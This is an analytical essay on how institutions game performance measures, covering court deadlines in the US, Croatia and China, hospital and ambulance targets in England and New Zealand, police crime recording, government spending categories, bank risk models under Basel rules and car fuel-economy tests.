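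The case for the list is that Congress wanted faster decisions and got them without paying or punishing anyone. Geyh reports that 19 of the 20 chief circuit judges who gave an opinion called the list "very effective" or "somewhat effective" against neglect and unjustified delay. These judges supervised the courts and belonged to the body that had opposed the list two years earlier. Geyh takes their support as an answer to much of the worry about quality, but it's a partial answer at best, since the question was about delay. The early counts are weak evidence too, because the number of overdue motions fell by 7% between the first and second reports and then rose by 7%.

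Whether a deadline helps the parties depends on why the judge is slow. Geyh separates delays that a judge can defend, such as those caused by too many cases or a complicated dispute, from those caused by neglect, indecision or poor organisation. A deadline does the parties no harm if it makes a judge pick up a neglected file, but it may lead to a wrong ruling if it makes a busy judge cut short the reading in a complicated case. This is the trade-off between speed and fairness in Petkun's model. Both kinds of delay count equally on the list, and the extra reversals suggest that it speeds up some rulings that needed the time.

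Suppose 1,000 motions have the shorter deadline and the losing side appeals one ruling in ten (an invented rate). Compared with the longer deadline, the shorter one saves roughly 23,000 days of waiting in total, and about four more rulings fail on appeal. That is nearly 6,000 days saved for each extra failure. The true saving is smaller, because of the later delays and because judges may have put off other motions. The count of failures also leaves out mistakes that nobody appeals. On the present evidence, the list looks more like a small gain with a real drawback than a failure, but a large number of unappealed mistakes would change that.

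### Monthly quotas in Croatia

Each Croatian judge must earn a set number of points a year for deciding cases, and the president of the court checks progress every month. Judges who repeatedly fall below 80% of the target can lose their posts. *Deadlines, Judicial Decisions, and Firm Outcomes*, by Chen and Nagarathinam, covers 4.1 million civil and commercial suits that Croatian courts decided between 2010 and 2016. Courts closed about 60% more cases than the daily average on the second-last day of the month, and about twice the average on the last day.

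Judges also took less time between the final hearing and the decision when they ruled late in the month. The parties appealed about 4.7% of these rulings, compared with a usual rate of about 4.3%. The difference is small, and an appeal doesn't show that the judge was wrong. Chen and Nagarathinam argue that a judge trying to meet a quota would save easy cases for the end of the month, which should lead to fewer appeals. That's reasonable, but judges may not choose cases this way. Cases that are quick to finish could still be ones that the losing side is likely to contest.

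Chen and Nagarathinam also report that firms sued in these cases had profits about a third lower after a ruling in the last ten days of the month than after one earlier in the month. It's hard to see how a somewhat hurried ruling could do that much damage to the average firm, so this result needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

### Closure rates in China

American and Croatian judges can improve their figures only by deciding cases, but Chinese courts could also improve theirs by refusing cases. For years, a standard measure of a Chinese court's efficiency was its closure rate, the number of cases closed as a percentage of the number accepted. Suppose a court accepts 1,000 cases by the end of October and closes 950 of them by 31 December. Its rate is 95%, leaving aside cases from earlier years. If it also accepts 150 cases in November and December but has time to close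 only 30 of them, the rate falls to 85%.

Chinese courts therefore avoided new cases towards the end of the year, as the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor describes in *Update on case filing reform and other challenges for Chinese courts and judges*. This kind of gaming is particularly bad for the public because a case the court won't accept gets no case number and doesn't appear in any count of delays. A reporter can at least find an overdue American motion in the court's files.

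The Supreme People's Court, China's top court, tried to build a better measure, the Case Quality Assessment System, which it tested from 2008 and formally introduced across the country in 2011. The system combined 31 indicators, grouped under fairness, efficiency and impact, into one score. The indicators included how often higher courts corrected a court's judgments, how many cases each judge closed, and how many disputes ended in mediation. Both courts and judges received scores, and Chen and Nagarathinam note that bonuses, promotion and demotion depended on the targets. In some cities the bonus could be as large as a judge's basic salary.

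The top court designed one of the efficiency indicators to stop courts from refusing cases that arrived late in the year. It measured the share of cases resolved within the legal time limit, normally six months, so a case that arrived in November no longer worsened that year's figure. But judges could pause the time limit, some for good reasons, such as waiting for a medical report, and others to hide idleness. The indicator therefore counted every case that ran past the normal limit as late, whatever the reason.

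That made the figure harder to game but also less fair. In 2012 a busy court in a rich coastal city examined 200 of its late cases, all of which had counted against it equally. In about 47% of them, the judge had a good reason and had followed the procedure for extending the time. In another 47%, the judge had given a reason but missed some of the steps. About 6% had bad excuses.

Courts could also improve other indicators on paper. In that court's province, the mediation rate made up 12% of the total score and the rate of withdrawn cases 5%. When two parties settle privately, the plaintiff usually withdraws the case. A senior official at the court urged judges to have such parties record their agreement as a court mediation instead, which raised the score without settling any more disputes. Some courts also moved cases into a more elaborate procedure just as the parties were about to settle,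 because mediation under that procedure counted for more.

Courts were competing against each other, so a court could have a very good figure and still rank poorly. Higher courts had overturned or sent back only 0.65% of the coastal court's cases, yet it ranked last in its city. A court in Shenzhen, by contrast, only had to stay below 12%.

National scores rose almost every year, but the top court ended the system in December 2014 after complaints from lower courts, lawyers and academics. It cancelled the court rankings, kept only the targets for legal time limits, and turned the other targets into reference data. It also told courts to stop avoiding cases at the end of the year.

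Some courts then accepted far more cases. Xinhua's *Courts accepting more cases after clearance quota removal* (2015) reports that the court in Weng'an County, south-west China, accepted 676 cases between 21 October and 21 November 2015, up from 311 in the same weeks of 2014. Both periods fall late in the year, so the season can't explain the difference.

The increase could have another explanation besides the end of the targets. In May 2015 China also simplified the filing of lawsuits and required courts to accept every legitimate one whenever it arrived. Filings across the country were up by 31.9% by the end of September, before the usual season for refusals. If Weng'an's filings had grown at that rate, the court would have accepted about 410 cases. The other 266 may be cases it would previously have turned away in the autumn. But a state news agency chose this county to illustrate a successful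 reform, and other counties may have changed much less. It would help to know how much the same court's filings rose in June and July.

The old targets also didn't disappear completely. In late 2015 He Fan, a judge at the top court, wrote that some court leaders who wanted "pretty data" were still setting unrealistic year-end targets. The top court went back to the closure rate as its main statistic for efficiency, and some judges said a few years later that little had changed, because their superiors still pushed them to close old cases. Many courts' computers now remind judges of cases near or past the time limit.

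Year-end refusals also continued. China Daily's *Courts warned to stop refusing to file new cases* (2021) reports that Qian Xiaochen, head of the top court's case filing division, threatened in November 2021 to expose courts that still turned people away. Qian said the courts were under pressure to resolve the disputes they already had. Chinese courts had accepted more than 30 million cases by the middle of that month, 11% more than a year earlier, and each judge was handling about 240 a year. A court with more work than it can manage has a reason to refuse cases whether or not anyone publishes its closure rate, so removing the target could only have solved part of the problem.

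## Changing what is counted: hospitals, police and public spending

Some Chinese courts improved their closure rate by turning cases away in November, which kept those cases out of the count. Hospitals, police forces and finance ministries can also change what is counted, but less noticeably. They can move a patient, a crime or a sum of money into another category, or start or stop timing at a point that improves the figure.

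### Three forms of target gaming

Bevan and Hood sort the gaming of targets into three forms, all of them common in Soviet planning.

The ratchet effect occurs when managers hold back performance so that next year's target stays low. Soviet factory directors, for example, took care not to beat the plan by much. Bevan and Hood cite research that found clear ratchet effects in health care cost targets in the 1990s.

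The threshold effect is the tendency to do just enough to meet a target. English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies (category A calls) within eight minutes, and they tended to meet that target without exceeding it. Critics alleged that some services managed this by moving depots from the countryside to towns. An ambulance in a town is close to more people, so the percentage rises, but rural patients wait longer.

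Output distortion means hitting a target at the expense of something the target doesn't measure. Because the rules for grading ambulance calls were imperfect, some patients in urgent need got a lower priority than less serious cases placed in category A. Bevan and Hood also count altering the recorded times as output distortion. It seems better to treat that separately, because it makes the record wrong but doesn't worsen patients' care.

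### Star ratings in the English health service

From 2001, the Department of Health gave each English health organisation a yearly star rating, which combined about 50 kinds of target into a single score. It published the ratings, and managers with poor results were more likely to lose their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also assessed their health services, but without public shaming or direct sanctions.

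Reported performance in England improved a lot. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by spring 2004, even though attendance rose. The ambulance target had existed since 1996, yet in 1999–2000 some services reached only 40% of category A calls in time. After the target began to count towards star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

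Some of the improvement in ambulance response times was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their times. In unaltered records, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly with each extra minute of response time. The records of a service that made these corrections instead show a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had rewritten times of between eight and nine minutes. Court decisions bunch before deadlines in a similar way, but the judges really did decide their motions sooner.

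The definitions also left ambulance services a lot of discretion. The share of emergency calls they put in category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and they could disagree about when to start timing a response.

Waiting times in emergency departments showed a milder peak at four hours. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while the government was measuring performance. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing the patients within four hours, which may have kept those ambulances from other emergencies. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for patients admitted as emergencies, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

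Patients noticed that family doctors were meeting their appointment target by refusing to book further ahead. A voter raised this with the prime minister, Tony Blair, during the 2005 election campaign, and he apparently had no idea it was happening.

In the studies that Bevan and Hood reviewed, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures. These numbers are rough because nobody audited the data systematically and much of the evidence was found by chance.

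### How a clock or a category changes a percentage

Suppose an ambulance service receives 1,000 category A calls a year and reaches 700 of the patients within eight minutes. It reports 70%, but the target is 75%. To meet the target honestly, its crews must reach another 50 patients in time.

The service could instead start the clock when the operator has taken down the address, rather than when the operator picks up the phone. This is one minute later, so every recorded time falls by a minute even though no ambulance arrives any sooner. If 50 of the late calls took between eight and nine minutes, they now count as on time, and the service reports 750 out of 1,000, or 75%.

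It could also move late calls to a less urgent category afterwards, which removes them from both the late calls and the total. Moving 67 of them raises the share of calls answered on time from 700 out of 1,000 to 700 out of 933, which is just over 75%.

The service could also add easy calls to the category being measured. If it upgrades 200 minor calls that its crews reached quickly, it reports reaching 900 of 1,200 calls on time, which is again 75%.

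If n of N cases are on time and the target is a share T, an institution can meet the target by removing at least N − n/T late cases or adding at least (TN − n)/(1 − T) punctual ones. Adding cases becomes much less practical as the target gets stricter. A hospital that treats 900 of 1,000 patients in time and needs 95% could remove 53 late patients, but would have to add 1,000 punctual ones. Removal is also harder to notice, because a fall from 1,000 patients to 947 could easily be ordinary variation between years, while a doubling would raise questions.

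### Six hours in New Zealand

In 2009 New Zealand required its hospitals to send 95% of emergency patients home, to a ward or to another hospital within six hours. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) looked for gaming at four mostly large hospitals, using records of every stay from 2007 to 2012.

One of their tests concerns rounding. Among patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes, about one in ten should have stayed exactly 360 minutes, or six hours. At Hospital 2 the share reached 24% in 2011, and Hospital 1 had the steepest rise. Although people do like round numbers, the excess appeared only after the target was introduced, except at Hospital 2, where it appeared earlier. Hospital 2 had set its own six-hour target in 2008.

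Another test measures the spike in stays that end just before the limit. Tenbensel and colleagues grouped the stays of patients who went on to a ward into 15-minute bands. They took the percentage in the last band before the limit and subtracted the average of the bands on either side. If the three bands hold 4%, 9% and 2% of patients, the spike is 9 − 3 = 6 points. In 2009 only Hospital 2 had a spike, and it was small, but by 2012 all four hospitals had one.

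| Hospital | Within six hours, April–June 2009 | Within six hours, October–December 2012 | Spike at the limit, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% | 94.9% | over 8 points |
| 2 | 78.7% | 96.2% | about 4 points |
| 3 | 62.6% | 84.8% | about 4 points |
| 4 | 55.5% | 97.8% | about 4 points |

Staff may have hurried as the limit approached, so a spike doesn't prove that anyone falsified a time. A researcher's 68 interviews with doctors, nurses and managers are more conclusive. Although the researcher never asked specifically about gaming, staff at all four hospitals described taking patients who were still in the department off the computer system. One staff member at Hospital 2 called the practice "quite unsafe".

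Hospitals also moved patients into short-stay units, where they remained under observation but their time no longer counted towards the six hours. This can be good care, but staff described using the units to avoid missing the target. Hospital 4 also counted patients as emergency department attendances when family doctors had referred them straight to the unit. In 2012, 24% of its emergency patients had a recorded stay of under 15 minutes.

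Tenbensel and colleagues say that this padding made the target significantly easier to reach, but the effect seems to have been smaller. Removing that 24% lowers the late 2012 figure from 97.8% to about 97.1%, still comfortably above the target. Hospital 4 probably gained more from having somewhere to send patients who were about to reach six hours.

Tenbensel and colleagues found that gaming was more common the closer a hospital came to the target, although they had expected the worst performers to game most. This makes sense for a target with a single threshold, because a hospital at 93% can reach it by adjusting a few records, while one at 63% would have to falsify too many for the attempt to be worthwhile. They also found that pressure and planning by senior managers explained the differences between hospitals better than the honesty of individual staff did.

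The consequences in New Zealand were mild by English standards. The government published results every three months, and the health minister put informal pressure on the chief executives of hospitals that did badly. Hamblin and Shuker (2020) point out in *Beyond Targets* that earlier studies had mostly found gaming where there were strong financial incentives or threats to people's jobs. In New Zealand, gaming occurred with only publicity and informal pressure from the minister.

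### How much of the improvement was real

Defenders of targets reply that patients really did wait less. The best evidence on this comes from measures that hospitals couldn't improve by moving patients or editing recorded times.

*New Zealand's emergency department target* compares the reported stay in the emergency department at four New Zealand hospitals with the total stay, which includes time in a short-stay unit. Reported stays kept falling until 2012, while total stays fell from 2008 to 2010 and then stopped falling. Greater use of short-stay units accounted for most of the difference. The early gain was therefore real, but much of the later reported improvement came from having more patients wait in short-stay units. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the target, but Tenbensel and colleagues think the early gains would have been unlikely without it.

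The rest of the UK offers a rough comparison group for England. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had officially waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Those three countries had seen no general improvement since 2000.

Some English hospitals had falsified their lists. Auditors who spot-checked 41 hospital trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Cheating on this scale seems unlikely to explain such a large gap between England and its neighbours.

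Patient surveys also point to a real but smaller gain in emergency departments. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours there rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05, when the official figure was 96%. Patients may misremember, or count from a different moment than the hospital does, so we can't attribute the whole 19-point gap to gaming. But hospitals don't fill in the surveys, so the eight-point rise is fairly good evidence that waits got shorter.

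None of this shows that care improved overall. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care.

Hamblin and Shuker describe gaming as "gilding the lily", meaning that it exaggerates an improvement that was real at first. This description fits New Zealand well, and it suggests that a target may be worth having for two or three years but much less so afterwards. They would prefer central government, hospitals and the public to agree on local aims, because staff have less reason to game a measure they helped to choose. Their evidence is limited and comes mainly from agreements between central and local government in the UK in the early 2000s. These agreements were associated with better results, but depended heavily on how well the parties carried them out.

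### Crimes that the police don't record

The police have to decide whether an event was a crime and, if so, which one, whereas a hospital can at least be sure that a patient has arrived.

In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the National Statistics label, its mark of quality, from police-recorded crime figures for England and Wales because of growing doubts about their reliability. Later that year the police inspectorate compared public reports with police records and estimated that forces failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33% for violent offences and 26% for sexual offences. Some of this under-recording was due to overwork or poor training rather than gaming.

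Recording has improved since then. The inspectorate estimated that forces recorded 80.5% of reported crimes in 2014 and about 92% in the early 2020s. But this improvement makes the trend in recorded crime harder to interpret. Even if the number of crimes reported to the police had not changed, the recorded total would have risen by about 15%, and a force that recorded crimes honestly would have looked worse than a careless one. The figures still had not regained the label when the statistics regulator reviewed them in 2024.

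### Crime categories in Washington, DC

The dispute in Washington has been mostly about how offences are classified. The Metropolitan Police Department's public crime figures cover nine kinds of serious offence. If someone fires a gun and hits nobody, an officer might class it as assault with a dangerous weapon, which appears in those figures, or as endangerment with a firearm, which doesn't.

The House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a report by the committee's Republican staff, describes such a case. A district commander reported a shooting as an assault with a dangerous weapon. An executive assistant chief sent word back that it was an endangerment, and the commander classed it that way. The staff interviewed seven serving commanders and one who was suspended. Several said that the police chief, Pamela Smith, berated people who brought her rising numbers and pushed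 for more use of the unpublished categories.

Smith resigned in December 2025 and strongly denied any wrongdoing, as Lybrand (2026), in *13 DC police officers placed on leave*, reports.

The investigation was also part of a political fight. In August 2025 President Trump had taken control of the city's police and accused the city of publishing fake crime numbers. WTOP's *Bowser slams ‘politically motivated’ House committee report on DC crime data* reports that Mayor Muriel Bowser attacked the staff report's motives, methods and timing. The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) argues that crime in the city had fallen significantly since 2023.

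Both parties could be right. Police data show homicides falling every year since 2023, according to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting*. Homicides are probably the hardest crime to hide, so this is good evidence that the city became safer. But we can't infer from it whether assaults, the easiest crimes to reclassify, fell as much as the public figures showed.

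Two other inquiries were less partisan or looked at more than testimony. The federal prosecutor's office found that the police had misclassified a significant number of reports in ways that made crime look lower, but it brought no criminal charges, according to AP's *Washington crime stats system experienced a ‘systemic breakdown’ of internal controls* (2026). The D.C. Office of the Inspector General then examined the years 2015 to 2025. According to its report, *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026), the department had closed its independent unit for checking crime reports in 2013 and never replaced it. The report also found that the department's records system had no basic controls over who could change data, and that the division responsible for spotting internal risks had never looked at the accuracy of crime reporting.

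The inspector general did not find that anyone had falsified figures on purpose, but this is weak evidence of innocence because the inspection examined the department's controls and left the question of misconduct to others. FOX 5 DC's *Decade-long breakdown in DC crime reporting revealed in inspector general report* adds that the system didn't consistently log changes to police reports, so an investigator looking for deliberate downgrading might find no trace of it.

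But two counts can differ without either being wrong. For 2025, the department's public system showed 126 homicides and the FBI's showed 116, and the inspector general considers both correct under their own rules. An assault with pepper spray may be a "simple assault" under the city's law, but it is an "aggravated assault" under the FBI's definitions. Someone who wanted crime to look high or low could choose between the two systems without misreporting anything.

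The department agreed with all five of the inspector general's recommendations. It has trained its officers in classification, begun to audit and restrict access to the records system, and set up an office to check reports. After a separate internal investigation, the interim chief, Jeffery Carroll, announced in May 2026 that 13 officers were on leave and could lose their jobs, but he gave no details of what they had done. He also insisted that crime had fallen.

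The department refused to have the new office also examine how the emergency call centre first classifies calls, which was part of the first recommendation. This is an unfortunate gap because the police don't write the call records themselves, and comparing those records with police reports can reveal crimes that were never counted. FOX 5 DC gives an example from August 2025, when a supervisor assumed that three emergency calls were about a single event. The call centre asked for clarification, and the calls turned out to be about three separate burglaries.

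### Moving money between categories

Governments also report their own spending, and those figures depend on categories as much as crime figures do. Hood and Piotrowska studied how British departments classified their spending from the early 1990s to the mid-2010s. They used official documents, more than 100 interviews with officials and observers, and three case studies.

In Britain, departments moved spending into categories that the government had promised to protect. From 2010 the government protected the health budget from cuts, but not local government's budget. In 2013 it created a fund through which the health budget helped to pay for social care, which local government had previously financed. The health budget kept its protected size but had more to pay for. NATO asks its members to spend 2% of national income on defence. For 2015 Britain added war pensions, some contributions to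 UN peacekeeping and the pensions of retired civilian staff to the total it reported. NATO's rules allowed these additions, but they made the new total hard to compare with earlier ones.

The largest sums were in the Private Finance Initiative. A private company borrowed the money to build a hospital or school, and the government paid it back in yearly instalments over 25 to 30 years. The scheme was meant to improve on government building projects, which often ran late and over budget. But the company's borrowing also didn't count as government debt, which the government had promised to limit. Investment through the scheme peaked at £8.6 billion in 2007–08. Even in 2016–17, up to £33 billion of these liabilities were missing from the national accounts measure of debt.

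The third case concerned the Ministry of Defence. New accounting rules in the early 2000s gave each department a separate budget for costs that involve no payment, such as the yearly loss in value of its equipment. A department that reduced those costs could, within limits, spend the savings as cash. In 2003 the ministry planned to convert £1 billion a year in this way for three years. The Treasury suspected that the ministry had originally overestimated the costs, and attributed 35% of the planned transfer to accounting changes contrived to show savings.

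A common statistical check would have missed most of this. Economists sometimes look for hidden spending by comparing the yearly change in a government's debt with its deficit, because over many years the two should roughly match. In Britain, the difference averaged close to zero from 2002 to 2016. Hood and Piotrowska also found that new categories, including some that the Treasury introduced to stop gaming, gave departments new boundaries to exploit.

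Hood and Piotrowska chose three cases in which departments had a clear reason to reclassify, and in all three the money moved in the direction their theory predicts. But they had no low-stakes categories for comparison, so they could not test whether, or by how much, gaming increases as the stakes rise. The decline of the Private Finance Initiative comes closest to a test. New reporting rules eventually brought its liabilities into estimates of public debt, which removed much of the reason to use it, and its use fell after 2008. But the financial crisis made private borrowing more expensive around the same time, and some projects failed dramatically, so we can't tell how much of the fall the new rules caused.

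## Running one's own test: banks, car makers and self-driving firms

Hospitals, police forces and finance ministries mostly count things that happen anyway, such as a patient's arrival or a payment to a contractor. Some private firms have more control over their figures because they design or run the test behind them. A bank builds the model that estimates its own risk, a car maker prepares the car for its fuel test, and a self-driving firm picks the roads on which it counts failures. AI developers are in a similar position when they test their own models. An outsider can check a count against the files, but to check a figure from a firm's own test, they need to know what a different risk model or test would have shown.

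### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

A bank funds its loans partly with debt, such as customers' deposits, and partly with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money. Capital absorbs losses, so regulators require a minimum. Banks tend to want less of it than regulators do, because others would bear some of the losses through deposit insurance or a possible bailout.

The 1988 rules of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, gave every ordinary company loan the same risk weight, so a bank needed as much capital for a safe borrower as for a risky one. This encouraged banks to lend to risky borrowers, who pay more interest. The next set of rules, Basel II, reached Germany in 2007 and let banks use their own models if supervisors approved them. The most important output of these models is the probability of default, the chance that a borrower will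 fail to pay within the next year. Regulators set the formula that converts this probability into a risk weight.

Suppose a bank makes a company an unsecured loan of €100 million and estimates the probability of default at 0.38%. The formula gives a risk weight of 65%, so the bank needs capital equal to 8% of €65 million, or €5.2 million. With an estimate of 0.49%, the weight would be 73% and the capital €5.84 million. The lower estimate frees €640,000, enough to support roughly €12 million of similar loans. Cutting an estimate by a tenth of a percentage point saves the most capital on the safest borrowers, because the formula is steepest for them.

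### What German banks reported

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 of 1,603 German banks that adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years each bank had some loans whose estimates set its capital requirements and others whose estimates did not yet. A company that defaults on one loan normally counts as defaulting on all of them, so two banks that lend to the same company are estimating the same probability of default.

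For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29% lower where they set the bank's capital. Those estimates were also too low. Between 2008 and 2012 they averaged 1.8%, but 2.6% of the loans defaulted. For the other loans, the average estimate was 2.6% and 2.2% defaulted. The recession can't easily explain this, because the same banks didn't underestimate defaults on the other loans. Poor modelling can't easily explain it either, because banks generally began using estimates to set capital in the portfolios where their models were best.

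Banks also charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9%. Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks knew the real risk. The evidence is suggestive, but they had to infer the interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

Banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates for the same company than well-capitalized banks did. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a figure loses the most information when poor performers are the most eager to game it, and that seems to have been the case here.

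The table divides the loans that counted towards capital into four equal groups by the bank's own estimate.

| Reported probability of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using estimates | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
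| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The capital columns cover only the unsecured part of each loan. Behn and colleagues calculate from these figures that the banks needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more than they were required to hold against the unsecured amounts.

Part of this shortfall may come from noise rather than gaming. Any imperfect model underestimates the risk of some borrowers, and those borrowers end up in the group with the lowest estimates, so defaults there would exceed the estimates even if nobody had a reason to understate them. But noise alone would also make the estimates in the highest group too high, and those were too low as well. In the comparison within companies, which avoids most of this problem, under-reporting was only about 7% larger for fairly safe companies than for fairly risky ones, a much smaller difference than the table suggests.

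Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the estimates for existing borrowers when their loans came under the new rules, which suggests that banks didn't go back and edit old estimates. But the estimates for loans made in the year after the rules began understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than the estimates for loans made in the year before. One possible reason is that loan officers stopped recording unfavourable impressions, such as doubts about a company's managers, that would have raised the estimate.

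A more innocent explanation is that the bank with the most optimistic model of a company needs the least capital to lend to it, so it can offer the best terms and win the business. Only that bank's estimate then goes into the records. The recorded risk estimates would therefore be too low even if every bank's model were right on average. The bank ends up with too little capital whether or not it meant to understate the risk. Behn and colleagues can't exclude this explanation, and they stress that they aren't alleging fraud.

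Supervisors would have found the problem hard to see in any single model. For a model covering 200 loans in the safest group, the reported rate of 0.06% implies about one default every eight years, while the actual rate of 0.53% produces about one a year. A supervisor who saw one default in the first year couldn't conclude much from it. Behn and colleagues could pool hundreds of thousands of observations, whereas supervisors assessed models one at a time.

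### Trading losses that exceed the forecast

For the shares, bonds and currencies that a bank trades, the main figure is value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. The bank's required capital is this figure scaled up to a ten-day period and then multiplied by at least three. Unlike a default estimate, value at risk is tested every day. If a bank reports $50 million and then loses $60 million in a day, regulators count an exception. An accurate model should have two or three exceptions a year. The multiplier starts to rise at five exceptions and reaches its maximum of four at ten exceptions.

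*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations on 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, compared with an expected 0.63. Their models were therefore too cautious in calm years and far too optimistic during the crisis. The average for the full period was 0.54, close to the expected figure, because these errors offset each other.

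Exceptions were also more common after a bank's own equity fell. A fall of one standard deviation led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, after allowing for lasting differences between banks and for events that affected all banks. Any extra risk that banks take when they are short of capital should raise their reported value at risk, not the number of times losses exceed it. Begley and colleagues estimate, with some simplifying assumptions, that a bank in this position understated its risk by about 20%.

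The penalty for under-reporting value at risk is weak. Suppose a bank's true ten-day value at risk is $100 million, so that it should hold three times that, or $300 million, in capital. If it reports $80 million, it holds only $240 million. If its daily results follow a bell curve, it should then have about eight exceptions a year, for which the Basel schedule raises the multiplier from 3 to 3.75. This brings its required capital back to $300 million, the amount it should have held from the start. By then the bank may have recovered or be able to raise capital more cheaply, and in a calm year it might face no penalty at all. However, regulators also examine the models of banks with many exceptions more closely, and can withdraw permission to use them.

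Another possible explanation for these results is that some banks were badly prepared for the crisis, and so lost capital just as their models failed. Begley and colleagues try to rule this out by looking at banks that had four to eight exceptions in the past three quarters. These banks expected extra scrutiny anyway, so they had less to lose from further exceptions. They averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, against 0.28 for banks with fewer past exceptions. But the first group contains only 24 observations, and a bank with many recent exceptions may just have a worse model.

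Their evidence on how banks set the figure is more helpful. Reported value at risk normally rises after volatile markets, but it followed past volatility less closely at banks that were short of capital. This suggests those banks used their discretion over the model's inputs to keep the figure down. Strategic under-reporting seems likely, but its size is quite uncertain because the evidence covers only 16 banks and one major crisis.

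### Limits on what a model may produce

The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) acknowledged that banks have an incentive to minimise risk weights when their capital requirements are based on their own models. It set minimum values for the probability of default and other model inputs. It also banned internal models for some risks, including losses from fraud, fines and failed systems, and restricted their use for loans to large companies.

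The reforms also created an output floor. A bank that uses its own models must report total risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5% of the total under the regulators' standard method. Suppose the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion. The bank must use €72.5 billion, which raises its capital requirement at 8% from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. Lowering its risk estimates further wouldn't reduce that requirement. But a bank with the same standard total whose models give €85 billion could still lower its total by €12.5 billion before reaching the floor.

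The floor also affects banks whose loans really are safe. pfandbrief.market's *EU implementation of Basel III reform completed*, an industry account, complains that it falls especially hard on lenders with many low-risk home loans. CEPS's *Do Not Blame Basel* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, defends the floor on the grounds that reported risk varied between banks by more than their portfolios could justify. Both points can be true, since a floor on the total applies whether a bank reports low risk because its loans are safe or because its model is optimistic.

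Governments have been slow to apply the floor. The Basel Committee originally wanted it to start in 2022 and reach its full level in 2027. The European Union began at 50% in 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% by 2030. Britain intends to apply the new rules from January 2027, with the full floor also due by 2030, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025).

American regulators want to go further for the largest banks. The OCC's bulletin *Regulatory Capital* (2026) describes a March 2026 proposal by the OCC and two other agencies to remove the approaches that rely on banks' own models of credit risk. Banks could still use models for trading risk, and Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* notes that the proposal rejects an output floor for those models. That may be defensible, because daily exceptions provide a check on trading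 models that is not available for default estimates, but the proposal would keep the kind of model that Begley and colleagues studied. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a final vote by the end of the year.

Standard weights bring back some of the problem that models were supposed to solve. A bank has a reason to prefer the riskier of two borrowers who carry the same weight. The American proposal is meant to limit this by varying the weights, for example with the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the home. Behn and colleagues doubt that models built by supervisors would avoid the problem either, since banks would adapt their lending to whatever the models missed.

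### Fuel tests and the Volkswagen case

For many years, the European Union rated cars' fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory. The car ran on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes. The ratings began to matter much more in the late 2000s, when several countries tied car taxes to them and a 2009 EU law limited the average emissions of each maker's new cars.

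In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), Reynaert and Sallee compared the ratings with Dutch drivers' fuel purchases and found that the gap between rated and actual fuel consumption grew sharply once the ratings carried these consequences. Using data from several countries, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated that the average gap for new cars rose from about 8% in 2001 to 39% in 2017. Fast driving and heavy traffic cause some gap in any year, but they can hardly explain such a large increase.

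Suppose a car's rated fuel consumption fell from 7 litres per 100 kilometres in 2001 to 5 litres in 2017, a 29% improvement. Adjusted for the average gap between rated and real consumption in each year, its real consumption fell by only about 8%, from about 7.6 litres to just under 7.

Much of the gap came from legal choices. A maker could test a light version of the car, pump up the tyres and run the test at the warm end of the permitted temperature range. It could also add equipment that saves fuel on the road but saves more in the laboratory. One example is a system that switches off the engine when the car stops, because the test included a lot of time standing still.

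Reynaert and Sallee argue that car buyers may even have gained on balance. Tuning a car for the test is cheaper than making it more efficient, and competition leads car makers to pass some of the saving on to buyers. In most of their simulations, the benefit of lower prices outweighed the harm from misleading ratings. But lower prices do not reduce emissions, which was the purpose of the limits.

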